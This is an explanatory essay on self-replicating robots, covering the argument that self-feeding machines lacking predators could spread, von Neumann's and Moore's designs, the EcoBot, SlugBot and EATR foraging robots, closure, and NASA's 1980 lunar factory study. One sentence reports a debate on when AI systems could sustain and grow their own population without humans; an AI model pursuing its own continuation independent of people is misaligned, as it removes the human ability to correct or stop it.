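# Self-replicating robots: natural predators and the need for molecular nanotechnology

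## The claim and the terms it uses

A self-replicating robot is a machine that builds a working copy of itself, which can then build further copies. Mathematicians and engineers have studied such machines since the late 1940s, usually for use in mining, manufacturing or space settlement. The machines have also worried people, because robots that copied themselves outdoors would resemble a species. Living species have natural enemies that keep their numbers down, but a machine of steel and silicon might have very few. Some people therefore argue that robots able to get what they need from their surroundings could one day multiply in the wild with little to stop them.

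The argument runs as follows:

1. Some robots can gather their own energy from their surroundings, for instance from sunlight or plant matter.
2. Robots of this kind could one day also copy themselves.
3. They would contain no meat, so few animals would have a reason to eat them.
4. With few natural predators, they could spread.

A separate question is whether self-copying robots need molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of things molecule by molecule, or whether ordinary furnaces, motors and machine tools are enough. If they need it, they must wait for a technology that does not yet exist. This question is easy to confuse with its converse. Hall argues in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* that molecular manufacturing needs self-reproducing machines to be as productive as its advocates hope. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether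 self-reproducing machines need molecular manufacturing.

### The terms

**Energetic autonomy** is a robot's ability to get all the energy it uses from its surroundings, without people refuelling or recharging it. A solar garden lamp has it because sunlight supplies all its power. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives itself back to its dock lacks it because the dock runs on mains electricity. A robot that runs on food also lacks it if people have to supply the food. Popular Science's *Robots That Eat Bugs and Plants for Power* (2009) described one such robot, EcoBot II, a tambourine-sized machine from Bristol that ran on flies its engineers fed it by hand.

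A machine **self-replicates** when it makes a working copy of itself that can make further copies. A strawberry plant does the same when it sends out a runner that takes root and grows into a plant with runners of its own. A photocopier does not self-replicate, because it copies only pages. The computer scientist Moshe Sipper uses "replication" for exact copying and "reproduction" for processes that involve mutation and evolution, but many writers treat the two words as synonyms.

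**Closure** is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-replicating system supplies for itself. A baker who keeps a sourdough starter alive never buys yeast but still buys flour, so her kitchen is closed for yeast and open for flour. Engineers often call a part that the system must import a "vitamin", after the substances that a human body needs and cannot make. People disagree about how large a system must be to need no vitamins. Participants in the online discussion *It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine* argued over whether the smallest technological system that can reproduce itself is the entire world economy. One participant replied that the economy would still work without any pianos, piano factories or piano teachers, so something simpler than the present economy must be enough.

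**Long-range self-reproduction** is reproduction by robots far from factories, supply lines and human help. A coconut that washes up on an empty beach and grows into a palm does the equivalent. A robot that can copy itself on a factory floor, with a warehouse of motors next door, might be unable to do so in a forest. The argument about predators requires robots that can reproduce in places like the forest, without that support.

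**Molecular nanotechnology** is a proposed way to build products by placing molecules one at a time under mechanical control. In ordinary chemistry, a chemist mixes the ingredients and lets the molecules bump into one another. Merkle and Freitas, in *Self-Replicating Systems in Nanotechnology*, describe the aim as arranging atoms cheaply in most of the ways that physical law permits. The machine that would place the molecules is called an assembler, and it could also build another assembler.

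The argument about "natural predators" concerns only living enemies. Ecologists use the broader term "natural enemies", which includes parasites, diseases and organisms that cause decay as well as animals that hunt. The argument does not cover competing robots. In a 1995 prediction archived by Elon University, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected such robots to fight only rarely, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can eat the pieces.

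### From Butler's clover to Drexler's assemblers

People imagined machines that reproduce before any machine could plausibly do it. According to one anecdote, Descartes told Queen Christina of Sweden that the human body was a machine, and she asked him how machines could reproduce. In 1802 the clergyman William Paley asked his readers to imagine finding a watch that produced other watches. Freitas and Merkle (2004) tell both stories in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a long survey of the field, and then discuss the English writer Samuel Butler, who took the Queen's question seriously.

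Butler published the essay "Darwin Among the Machines" in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he argued that machines already had a reproductive system, even though people make them. He pointed out that red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. On this view, people are part of the machines' reproductive system, as the bee is part of the clover's. To reproduce, Butler's machines therefore need the kind of outside help that long-range self-reproduction excludes.

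The mathematics came later. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a recent history of the subject, credits John von Neumann with developing the first theory of self-reproducing machines almost single-handedly in the late 1940s and early 1950s. He imagined a machine that followed a stored description of itself to build a duplicate from the wires, relays, batteries and other components in a stock room. Few people outside his lectures knew of the work until John Kemeny described it in *Scientific American* in 1955.

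A year later the same magazine published a much more practical proposal, *Artificial Living Plants*, by Edward F. Moore (1956). Moore thought that nobody would ever build von Neumann's machine, since it had no use except as a demonstration. He wanted a machine that would copy itself from natural materials. It would stand on the seashore and take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium, chlorine and other elements from the sea, and silicon and perhaps iron from the beach. Sunlight would power it, through a solar battery or a steam engine. The machine would refine these materials, make them into gears, wires, pipes and tanks, and assemble a copy of itself. People would then harvest the machines much as they harvest cotton or mahogany. Scientific American (1956) advertised the scheme as possibly more feasible than spaceships, and more profitable.

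Moore preferred such a machine to an ordinary automatic factory because a factory turns out goods at a constant rate, while a population that copies itself grows exponentially. If each machine takes a time T to produce one more, and none are lost, a single machine becomes 2^(t/T) machines after a time t. If T is one year, there are 2^30 machines after thirty years, a little over a billion. Moore wanted a doubling time of six months or a year, and thought the machine would be a poor investment if it doubled no faster than money at compound interest.

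Moore also saw that a machine's size affects how quickly it can copy itself. The energy needed to make a machine grows roughly with its mass, and so with the cube of its length, but the sunlight falling on it grows only with its area, the square of its length. The time needed to collect enough energy for a copy therefore grows in proportion to length, so the machine should be small, or at least very thin. He compared it with living plants, noting that algae on a pond can double in less than a week, while a sequoia may take centuries.

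Moore allowed for deaths in his population of machines from internal failures, degeneration and natural catastrophes such as earthquakes and hurricanes, but his list of causes did not include predators. He did see crowding as a limit. Machines that stayed where they were built would block one another's sunlight, so each would need wheels or a propeller to move away. Left to reproduce indefinitely, they "would soon fill up the oceans and the continents", and he called for international controls on where people could grow them. He thought the chemistry would be the hardest part and might have to wait for advances over the technology of his day.

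The physicist Freeman Dyson discussed self-reproducing machinery in a lecture at Birkbeck College, London, on 16 May 1972. In Dyson (1972), *The World, The Flesh and the Devil*, the term means the imitation of a living organism's function and reproduction in non-living materials, with a computer program in place of DNA and a miniature factory in place of proteins. He imagined a single "egg machine" whose offspring would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens. Dyson assumed that people would always control the programs, but he warned that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He suspected that on Earth people might prefer to have corals and oysters collect their minerals more quietly. He thought the machines were better suited to space. Because iron, aluminium and silicon need no water, the machines could multiply on the Moon or among the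 asteroids, using sunlight and rock.

Moore's and Dyson's machines were large and made of familiar materials. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) moved the discussion to the molecular scale. According to Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World*, Drexler foresaw tiny self-replicating robots, called assemblers, that would do all the work of manufacture by positioning molecules. Freitas and Merkle credit him with the first discussion of safeguards for replicators of that size. After Drexler, people who worried about runaway replication were often thinking of machines too small to see.

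### Parts or raw materials, copies or products

The term "self-replicating machine" covers machines as different as von Neumann's, which starts from a stock room, and Moore's, which starts from a beach. Von Neumann pointed out that choosing complicated enough parts makes the problem trivial. Freitas and Merkle report an example from a NASA study in which self-replication is very simple because the robot only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. At the other extreme, Douglas Hofstadter asked for a machine that mines and smelts iron ore, casts nuts, bolts and sheet metal, and assembles them into a replica of itself. A claim that a robot "can copy itself" therefore means little unless we know what the robot started with.

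In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) classify self-replicating machines by what they do besides copying themselves. A *standard-replicator* only makes faithful copies of itself. An *evo-replicator* makes copies that can differ slightly and pass on their differences, so natural selection can act on them and the line may become better adapted or more complex. A *maker-replicator* produces goods for people as well as copies of itself. An *evo-maker-replicator* can both evolve and produce goods, and Taylor and Dorin place von Neumann's theoretical design in this category.

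Moore's plants fit the description of maker-replicators. He wanted each generation built from the same blueprints, because a machine able to mutate might develop undesirable characteristics. According to Taylor and Dorin, most people who work on maker-replicators share that caution and see evolution as a danger that designs should prevent. Researchers interested in evo-replicators want evolution, partly to study how intelligent life arose and partly as a possible route to more advanced artificial intelligence. The argument about predators requires only a standard-replicator that can start from whatever materials lie around it, even if it doesn't evolve or make useful products.

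### Which steps are in print

The argument seems to have no single author. Its parts come from different places, and some have a much longer paper trail than others.

Engineers claim in print that robots they have built or propose to build can draw energy from their surroundings. The alarm about this has come mostly from the public. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* reported the reaction to EATR, a proposed vehicle whose makers had to explain that it would burn only plants.

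There is also a published literature on machines that both power and copy themselves, beginning with Moore. *AutoFac* (2021) proposes an automated robot designer and fabricator that would keep adapting its robots' bodies and controllers, potentially for years, while managing its own limited resources. In *Artificial life*, Gershenson and Čejková (2021) list challenges for their field for 2050, including getting artificial agents "out of the lab and into the wild" and keeping them going there, over several generations of self-reproduction if necessary. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could maintain and increase their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this will be possible soon, while Lee thinks it may never be.

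All of these writers treat copying as a design goal. The looser suggestion that today's foraging robots are an early stage of robots that will breed is informal speculation, as is much of the talk about self-feeding robots living outdoors. For example, J. R. Molloy describes guns that live in the forest and gardening robots that eat their own clippings in a mailing-list message, but concedes there that long-term maintenance without people is an unsolved problem.

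The step about meat is informal too. Moore left predators off his list of hazards without saying why, and Drexler mentioned in passing that artificial plants might crowd the biosphere with "inedible foliage", but neither is a worked-out argument about what animals would eat.

Moore has argued that self-replicating machines could spread on beaches and oceans, and *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* argues that nanorobots could spread by turning the natural environment into copies of themselves. Both arguments start from how fast the replicators copy themselves. According to the enemy release hypothesis in ecology, a species spreads faster in a new region where its natural enemies are missing. Ecologists proposed this for living things, and extending it to robots is also speculation.

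Published work supports both sides of the question of whether self-replicating robots need molecular nanotechnology. Drexler tied replication to assemblers. Moore had gears, screws and lubricating oil in mind, and Merkle and Freitas, who are nanotechnology researchers themselves, say that engineers could implement several self-replicating manufacturing designs in the relatively near future.

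## How robots draw energy from their surroundings

Some robots gather their own energy, so the first step of the argument is sound. But the robots that made headlines for digesting flies or burning twigs have barely managed to power themselves. The robots that have kept going for months or years run on sunlight, wind and waves.

Whatever energy source it uses, a robot has to find the energy, collect it, convert it into electricity or motion, store what it can't use at once, and use it to do its work. A solar panel finds and collects energy by lying in the light, while a plant-eating robot has to recognise a plant, drive to it, cut it up, load it and later dump the ash. Losses at each stage compound. If a robot turns 15 per cent of the energy in its food into electricity, and 60 per cent of that electricity into motion, only 9 per cent of the food's energy becomes motion.

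### When foraging pays

Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Energetically autonomous robots*, require an energetically autonomous robot to stay viable for long periods without falling into "irrecoverable debt in any vital resource". Its tasks must also need more energy than it had at the start, which rules out a machine that runs only on its initial supply. They compare this with the biologist Stuart Kauffman's definition of an autonomous agent, which must both reproduce itself and do work, but they do not require reproduction.

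The energy part of this comes down to a simple sum. Suppose a robot eats n meals in a time T. Each meal contains energy E, and the robot converts a fraction η of it into electricity. Finding and collecting a meal costs energy C, and the robot draws a power P all the time, even when idle, to run its computer, sensors and pumps. It gains energy overall if

n(ηE − C) > PT

If the usable energy from a meal, ηE, is less than the energy spent on it, C, the robot loses energy with every meal, and more food won't help. If ηE is only slightly larger than C, the robot can still run out of energy, because the small surplus from each meal may not cover what it uses while idle. It also needs enough energy storage to last through the longest gap between meals. A self-replicating robot would need a further surplus to build its copy.

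### Robots that digest their food

In a microbial fuel cell, bacteria convert the chemical energy in food into electricity. The cell has two compartments separated by a membrane. In the first, which contains no oxygen, bacteria break down food and pass electrons to an electrode. The electrons flow through a wire to a second electrode, doing useful work on the way, while hydrogen ions cross the membrane. At the second electrode, the electrons and hydrogen ions combine with oxygen to form water.

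Stuart Wilkinson, an engineer at the University of South Florida, built the first robot to run on such cells. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land*, the idea began in 1996 when a student's exploding beer bottles made Wilkinson think that gas from fermenting sugar could turn a robot's wheels. A gas engine was a poor way to run electronics, so he turned to fuel cells. He called his robots "gastrobots". The first, Gastronome or "Chew Chew", was a small train of three wagons that ran round a track in his laboratory. MIT Technology Review (2001) reported that its *E. coli* bacteria ate sugar and charged a battery, which drove the motor. The robot didn't forage, since people supplied the sugar, and it couldn't have lived on leaves because it had no working way to get rid of waste.

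The Bristol team behind the EcoBots also started with sugar. EcoBot-I weighed 960 grams and crept towards light without a battery or solar panel, according to the University of the West of England's *EcoBot I*. Its cells used up ferricyanide, a chemical it was very unlikely to find outdoors. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* reports that its by-products eventually poisoned it.

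EcoBot-II used oxygen from the air instead of the ferricyanide, and whole dead flies instead of the sugar. It carried eight fuel cells in a ring, each holding sewage bacteria and one fly. The cells slowly charged a bank of capacitors. When the charge reached a set level, the robot used it all to move a centimetre or two towards a lamp, take the temperature and send the reading by radio. Then it waited for the capacitors to recharge. The researchers ran the cells down before adding the flies, so that the robot's energy would come from the flies and not from leftover food.

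A fly contained about 88 joules, so eight flies supplied 701 joules. In the long trials, Melhuish and colleagues ran the robot until the food was used up. It lasted 264 hours, made 150 moves and covered about two metres. It spent 9.5 joules on those moves, roughly a thousandth of the energy in an AA battery, for an efficiency of 1.35 per cent. The paper also reports that the robot moved about 2 centimetres every 14 minutes for 12 days, which would come to some 25 metres. It probably kept up this pace only shortly after feeding, since in the shorter runs a freshly fed robot made 42 moves in a little over six hours.

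The cells did much better on the bench than they did in the robot:

| Food | Efficiency of the cells alone | Efficiency of the robot over 50 cm | Time to cover 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 0.22% | 0.07% | 15.3 hours |
| Rotten peach | 9.6% | 0.75% | 7.7 hours |
| Flies | 15.9% | 0.39% | 6.2 hours |

The robot's figures are low partly because these runs ended at a finish line, when most of the food was still uneaten. But even the run to exhaustion reached only 1.35 per cent, less than a tenth of what the cells achieved in bench tests with flies.

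People had to feed EcoBot-II by hand, wet its electrodes with artificial seawater once a day, and top up its cells with rainwater. The robot also had no way to remove its own waste.

In *EcoBot-III*, Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues describe a robot of the same name with an artificial digestive system, designed to collect its own food and water. It moved along a steel track in a heated enclosure, taking in waste water at one point and tap water at another. A stomach broke the food down, a pump sent the mixture to 48 fuel cells in two tiers, and another pump squeezed out the undigested remains every 24 hours. The Engineer reports that the robot ran for seven days, until a pump broke.

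That was an advance, because the robot used its energy to fetch more food. But people had filled the dispensers and laid the track, so the food was always in the same place. The robot also produced very little power. The Engineer gives the maximum output of one cell as 50 watts, which must be a mistake for 50 microwatts, since a cell in EcoBot-II averaged about 20 microwatts. If so, all 48 cells produced at most about 2.4 milliwatts, and a five-watt phone charger delivers about two thousand times as much.

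Later work tried to make food easier to collect. *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots* (Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2016) presents a design for a soft mouth and a fuel-cell stomach for aquatic robots. A swimming robot can take in food with the surrounding water instead of picking up each piece with an arm.

### Why hunting rarely pays

Before the EcoBots, the same Bristol group tried to build "the world's first artificial predator" (Kelly, Holland and Melhuish, *SlugBot*, 2000). The robot was meant to live free on farmland, catch slugs and ferment their bodies into biogas, its only source of energy.

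The robot's designers chose slugs as its prey because slugs are slow, soft and plentiful, and farmers want to get rid of them. *Towards True Robot Autonomy*, from the University of the West of England, reports that a field of winter wheat can hold up to 200 slugs per square metre. The robot looked for them under red light, in which slugs appear bright and grass dark. Stones also appear bright, so the software drew a box around each bright patch and checked how much of the box the patch filled. A slug is long and thin and fills little of its box, while a round stone fills most of it.

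Much of the design was meant to save energy. Driving over soft soil takes a lot of energy, so the robot had a 1.5-metre arm that could search a wide circle from one spot. The fermenter and generator were too heavy to carry, so they would stay in one place, where the robot would bring its catch and recharge.

By May 2001 the prototype could find a plastic slug in the laboratory and "almost collect" it. The University of the West of England's *SlugBot* adds that the gripper couldn't reach into deep dips in the ground. The robot also couldn't find its way back to the fermenter. The Engineer says the arm caught slugs well enough, but that the power system was never going to produce enough energy for the robot to run by itself.

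A rough estimate shows how little energy a robot could get from slugs. A one-gram slug that is nine-tenths water contains 2.2 kilojoules if its dry matter holds as much energy as a fly's, about 22 kilojoules per gram. A system that is 10 per cent efficient would turn that into 220 joules of electricity, which a camera, computer and arm drawing 20 watts together would use in 11 seconds. The robot would have to find a slug, pick it up, carry it home and return to the hunt in less time than that, all night. It would also use energy idling by day, when slugs are mostly underground.

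A predator uses more energy per meal when its prey runs away. If it catches one animal in five attempts, each meal has to supply the energy for five chases. Living predators can manage this partly because muscle turns roughly a fifth of the energy in food into work. EcoBot-II converted 1.35 per cent, and at that rate each fly powered about 25 centimetres of travel. To live by driving from fly to fly, it would have needed to find a stationary fly within 25 centimetres of the last.

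A robot that traps its prey saves most of the energy it would spend chasing it. EcoBot-III's designers planned to lure flies with pheromones and ultraviolet light, but the robot used liquid food in its seven-day run. They had a stricter test in mind for EcoBot-IV. They would shut the robot in an arena with maggots, let the maggots turn into flies, and see whether the robot kept running after it had used up the energy they gave it at the start. The bait might also attract other animals.

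### EATR and the plants it never ate

Burning releases the energy in plants much faster than digestion does. This was the idea behind EATR, the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, which Robotic Technology Inc. planned with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Robotic Technology Inc.'s *EATR* describes a robot that would use cameras and laser sensors to distinguish wood, grass and paper from rock, metal and glass. An arm with a three-fingered hand and a saw would cut the fuel and load it into a combustion chamber. The heat would drive an engine and generator to charge a battery. The engine would be an external combustion engine, in which the fire burns outside the cylinders, so it could run on almost anything that burns.

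The makers built much less than this. In July 2009 Cyclone Power Technologies, which supplied the engine, announced that it had connected a compact biomass furnace to a steam generator and made enough steam for a 16-horsepower engine, as Renewable Carbon's *Peaceful Diet* reported. Biodiesel Magazine put the cost of the project at $850,000. The test covered only the conversion step. Scientific American reported that month that the software for recognising plants was still months away, and that the makers had yet to work out how the robot would chop and load its fuel. Until then, designers of self-driving vehicles had programmed them to treat vegetation as an obstacle.

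Under the company's plan for demonstrating EATR, driving was optional, the equipment could sit on a trailer, and the engine would not power the vehicle's wheels. Robert Finkelstein, the company's president, expected to show the engine and furnace working together by April 2010, and Popular Science expected a complete foraging prototype by 2011. In December 2010, however, Scientific American's *A Wandering, Plant-Eating Robot* reported that EATR was confined to a stationary test platform at the University of Maryland. Finkelstein now expected a mobile version in 2012.

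The EATR project seems to have ended without an announcement, and there is no sign that the robot was ever finished. Gizmodo's *Remember EATR, the Military Robot That Was Supposed to Eat Humans?* concluded that, as far as its writer knew, the makers had scrapped the plans. Hallie Siegel of Robohub also called the project abandoned. Robotic Technology Inc.'s *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project*, a web page with a 2025 copyright notice, still lists EATR among the company's current projects but reports no finished robot.

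EATR is best known for reports by Fox News and other outlets in July 2009 that it could draw energy from human corpses, which it was never meant to do. The two companies denied this, pointing out that desecrating the dead is a war crime, and Fox changed its story. Gizmodo notes that the makers had never claimed the robot would eat the dead. No robot existed that could have done so, since Cyclone had only a furnace and a steam engine to show.

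Despite the denial, Popular Science's *Darpa's Self-Feeding Sentry Robot is Not a Man-Eater, Company Protests* pointed out that a furnace that burns wood can also burn flesh. The makers were relying on software to keep flesh out of it. Finkelstein said that the robot would ignore even a chocolate layer cake, because it wouldn't recognise the cake as food. Flesh would also be a bad fuel because it is mostly water, which the fire has to boil off first. Crematoria burn gas or oil for that reason.

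### What 150 pounds of plants would buy

Robotic Technology projected that 3 to 12 pounds of dry vegetation would yield one kilowatt-hour of electricity, or 3.6 megajoules. Dry plant matter holds about 18 megajoules per kilogram, so 3 pounds (1.36 kg) contain about 24.5 megajoules and 12 pounds about 98. The projection therefore implies an efficiency of about 4 to 15 per cent, which is believable for a small steam engine. Fresh grass is mostly water, so the robot would have to gather several times that weight of it.

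The makers' other projection, 100 miles on 150 pounds of vegetation, is harder to believe because it requires close to the best efficiency in the range of 3 to 12 pounds per kilowatt-hour. At 12 pounds per kilowatt-hour, the vegetation would yield 12.5 kilowatt-hours, and the vehicle would have to travel eight miles on each, about twice as far as an ordinary electric car manages on a road. At 3 pounds, it would yield 50 kilowatt-hours, and the vehicle would need to travel only two miles on each, which is possible on a good surface but optimistic for a Humvee crossing rough country.

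At its full power of 16 horsepower, or about 12 kilowatts, such an engine would burn between 36 and 143 pounds of dry vegetation an hour. At the highest rate, the robot's arm would have to find, cut and load a pound every 25 seconds.

In a sunny place, about 5 kilowatt-hours of sunlight fall on a square metre in a day. A one-square-metre solar panel that converts 20 per cent of it yields one kilowatt-hour, as much as EATR would have got from its 3 to 12 pounds of plants. The panel needs no arm, saw or furnace, but in a northern winter its yield can fall to a tenth of that amount.

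Robotic Technology argued that sunlight alone couldn't power most ground vehicles. That is probably right for a military vehicle on a schedule. Five square metres of solar panel on a Humvee would collect about 5 kilowatt-hours on a sunny day, enough for ten miles at two miles per kilowatt-hour. A robot in the wild would have no schedule, so ten miles a day might be plenty.

Plants store perhaps 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, so even an engine that is 15 per cent efficient captures only about 0.15 per cent of the original light, against a solar panel's 20 per cent. But plants have already done the collecting, so a foraging robot can burn years of growth from a whole hillside, while a panel gets only the light that falls on it that day. Ioannis Ieropoulos, who led the EcoBot work, made a similar point to The Engineer when he said that in nature stationary plants live on sunlight,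 while animals, which move about, eat. Fuel cells also work in sewers and other dark places where a panel is useless.

### The robots that have lasted

On land, the longest-lived robot to run on energy it gathered itself was NASA's solar-powered rover Opportunity, which landed on Mars in January 2004 for a mission of about three months. It had driven about 45 kilometres by June 2018, when a dust storm cut off its sunlight and it stopped working. It was very slow. When it passed 30 kilometres, The Engineer noted that the crew of Apollo 17 had covered more than 34 on the Moon in three days. The later rovers Curiosity and Perseverance make their electricity from the heat of plutonium brought from Earth, so they are not energetically autonomous in the sense used here.

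At sea, robots can collect two kinds of energy at once. Liquid Robotics' Wave Glider has a surface float joined to underwater fins, which turn the rise and fall of the waves into forward motion. Solar panels power its electronics. In 2011 and 2012, a Wave Glider crossed the Pacific from California to Australia in just over a year. Saildrone's uncrewed vessel uses a rigid sail for propulsion and solar panels for its instruments, and in 2019 one sailed around Antarctica in 196 days.

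Flying is harder, because an aircraft can't stop and wait for sunrise. Zephyr, a very light solar aircraft developed by Airbus, charges its batteries by day and flies on them through the night. It stayed up for 64 days in 2022, and its operator, AALTO, reported a flight of 67 days in 2025. DARPA had hoped to keep an aircraft up for five years in an earlier programme, Vulture.

Even the shortest of these missions lasted more than five times as long as EcoBot-II ran on eight flies. People built and launched all of these robots, and could recover and repair the ones on Earth.

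## What a self-feeding robot would still need in order to copy itself

The Wave Glider that crossed the Pacific gathered all the energy it used on the way, but it couldn't make any of its own parts. Gathering energy and making copies are separate abilities, though they are easy to confuse because animals have both. Grass gives a rabbit energy as well as the carbon, nitrogen and minerals needed to make more rabbits, since a rabbit's body consists of much the same substances as its food. A robot made of steel and copper can get only energy from grass, so it has to find its building materials somewhere else, turn them into parts and assemble the parts correctly.

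### How a machine can carry its own plans

An old logical objection to self-copying is that a machine would need a description of itself to do it. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever.

Von Neumann avoided this by using one description in two ways. According to *From Idea to Reality*, his machine had a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit, and worked from a tape that held a coded description. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, writes Φ(X) for the description of a machine X. The constructor, A, reads Φ(X) and builds X. The copier, B, makes a second Φ(X) without interpreting it. The controller, C, runs the other two, puts the new tape into the new machine and switches it on. So

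A + B + C, with the tape Φ(X), makes X with the tape Φ(X).

If the tape describes A, B and C themselves, then

The machine A + B + C, given the tape Φ(A + B + C), makes another A + B + C with its own copy of the tape.

The offspring now has everything its parent had. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the parent copies it without needing to interpret it.

Living cells work in a similar way. Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, matches the constructor with the ribosome, which builds proteins, and the copier with RNA polymerase, which copies genetic text. (A different enzyme, DNA polymerase, makes the copy that a daughter cell inherits.)

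*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes two other ways to avoid the regress. A machine can hold only part of its own description and infer the rest from what it does, or pairs of machines can take turns reading and duplicating each other. Von Neumann's constructor can build anything for which it has a description and the parts, including another constructor. This also answers an argument some people had made that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, since an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars could make an assembly line.

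A self-feeding robot would still need parts. Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, assumed a practically unlimited supply of them and wrote that there was "no question of producing matter out of nothing". Lano's version, a computer simulation, also starts with as many ready-made blocks as it needs, and it has no gravity. *From Idea to Reality* points out that von Neumann's work left out fuel, energy and self-maintenance.

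Von Neumann's machine could copy itself if somebody supplied power and parts. A self-feeding robot supplies its own power but lacks the machine's constructor, copier and tape.

### Four kinds of closure

Closure has four components. A system has energy closure if it can produce enough usable energy to build its copy, and matter closure if it can get all the substances it needs from its surroundings. It has parts closure if it can turn those substances into every part of the copy, and information closure if it can direct all this work without outside instructions. Freitas and Gilbreath add that a system has to make enough of everything, and make it fast enough. For example, a robot that wears out in ten years can't finish a copy that takes fifty years to build.

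Energetic autonomy gives a robot energy closure at most, and perhaps not even that. To build a copy, the robot needs surplus energy and may also need a different kind of energy, since a battery that can turn a wheel may be useless for melting iron.

Matter closure depends on what the ground contains. Freitas and Gilbreath calculate how much raw soil a system must process for each kilogram of machine. If an element makes up a fraction O of the machine and a fraction I of the soil, and the system extracts it with efficiency E, then it needs

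R = O / (E × I)

kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The study takes E as 0.93. Its figures for the dark plains of the Moon give 13.2 per cent iron and 14.4 parts per million copper. A machine that is half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram to supply the iron. If it were also 1 per cent copper, it would need about 750 kilograms of soil to supply the copper. The same soil can yield both metals, so the scarcest one sets the total.

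The study's lunar factory used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A factory that used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry would have needed 2,984 kilograms. In every case in the study, the first 90 per cent of the materials took only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, so most of the digging was for the last tenth. A robot designed to copy itself in the wild should therefore use only a few common elements.

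Parts closure has a similar problem. To make a gear, a robot needs a gear-cutting machine, which contains parts that need machines of their own. Suppose that a design starts with N kinds of part, and that making each kind requires, on average, r new kinds. The full list has

N(1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

kinds of part. If r is a half, the list grows to 2N and stops. If r is 0.9, it grows to 10N. If r is 1 or more, it never ends, and the machine can't be finite. The study argues that r must be below 1 for industry as a whole, because industry already makes all its own machines out of a finite number of parts. But industry is very large, and the study concedes that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

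The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which today fits on a cheap memory card. Acting on the description is harder than storing it, because the machines also have to notice and correct whatever goes wrong. The study allowed for people on Earth to supervise the factory by radio if necessary. A factory that needed this supervision would lack information closure even if it made all its own parts.

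### Simple inputs need a complicated robot

In Chirikjian (2022), *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, the engineer Gregory Chirikjian proposes a measure of how much of the work a self-replicating system really does. He calls it the degree of self-replication:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system / complexity of an input part

Suppose a robot consists of ten modules, each with a thousand components, and copies itself by snapping ten new modules together. If we measure complexity by counting components, the robot's is 10,000 and each module's is 1,000, so the degree is 10,000 divided by 1,000, or 10. If the robot could assemble a copy from single components, the degree would be 10,000. Chirikjian puts the degree of robots built so far in the tens or hundreds, and suggests that a bacterium, which assembles itself from small molecules, might have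 a degree in the millions.

The degree of self-replication depends on how we measure complexity. Besides counting components, Chirikjian suggests counting assembly steps, the energy used, or the length of the computer program that makes the part. When the inputs differ a lot, he recommends dividing the robot's complexity by that of the most complicated input. If a robot imports a computer chip with a billion transistors and we count each transistor as a component, the chip accounts for nearly all of the robot's complexity. The degree then falls to about 1, which means that by this measure the robot does almost none of the work of copying itself.

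A robot can raise its score by accepting simpler inputs, but then it needs more equipment, which it must also copy. To start from steel bars it needs a lathe, and to start from ore it needs a furnace as well. Chirikjian sees this trade-off as the basic difficulty of self-replication. He recommends supplying light, complicated items such as computers and lasers from outside, partly because it is practical and partly because a machine that depends on deliveries can't replicate out of control for generations. A cautious designer would therefore deliberately leave out the ability to replicate without deliveries, which the argument about predators requires.

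Inputs also vary in how disordered they are, which Chirikjian measures with entropy. If a part may lie in any of N equally likely orientations, a robot needs log₂ N bits to know which. A cube with a different mark on each face can sit squarely in 24 ways, so the robot needs 4.6 bits. It needs none for a blank cube, which looks the same in all 24. Symmetrical parts therefore make copying easier. In a factory, people remove most of the disorder by laying the parts out in trays before the robot starts, but a robot in a forest would have to find its iron and copper scattered through soil and rock.

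### NASA's factory on the Moon

The NASA team met at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980 and tried to design a system that would use soil as its raw material. They planned a factory that would start from a 100-metric-ton "seed" landed on the Moon.

Five paving robots would melt the lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and carry the soil to chemical plants, which would separate it into elements with hydrofluoric acid. A fabrication section would cast parts from basalt and metal and trim them with lasers, and assembly robots would put the parts together. A roof of solar cells would cover the whole factory, a disc 120 metres across. After a year of unpacking, the factory would make 100 tons of its own components each working year, enough for one copy.

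Freitas and Gilbreath give two growth schedules. In the slower schedule, each factory builds a copy of itself, so the number of factories doubles every working year. In the faster schedule, all the factories work together on each new factory, so N factories finish the next one in 1/N of a year.

| Working years | Calendar years | Factories, each building its own copy | Factories, all sharing the work |
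|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 15 | 30 | 16,384 | 1,835,426 |
| 18 | 36 | 131,072 | 36,865,517 |

According to the study, output could reach about a million tons a year "in just 10 years". This figure assumes the faster schedule and counts only working years. The table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the long lunar night. On the slower schedule, output after the same twenty calendar years would be 51,200 tons a year. Both schedules assume that nothing breaks down permanently and that no supply runs out.

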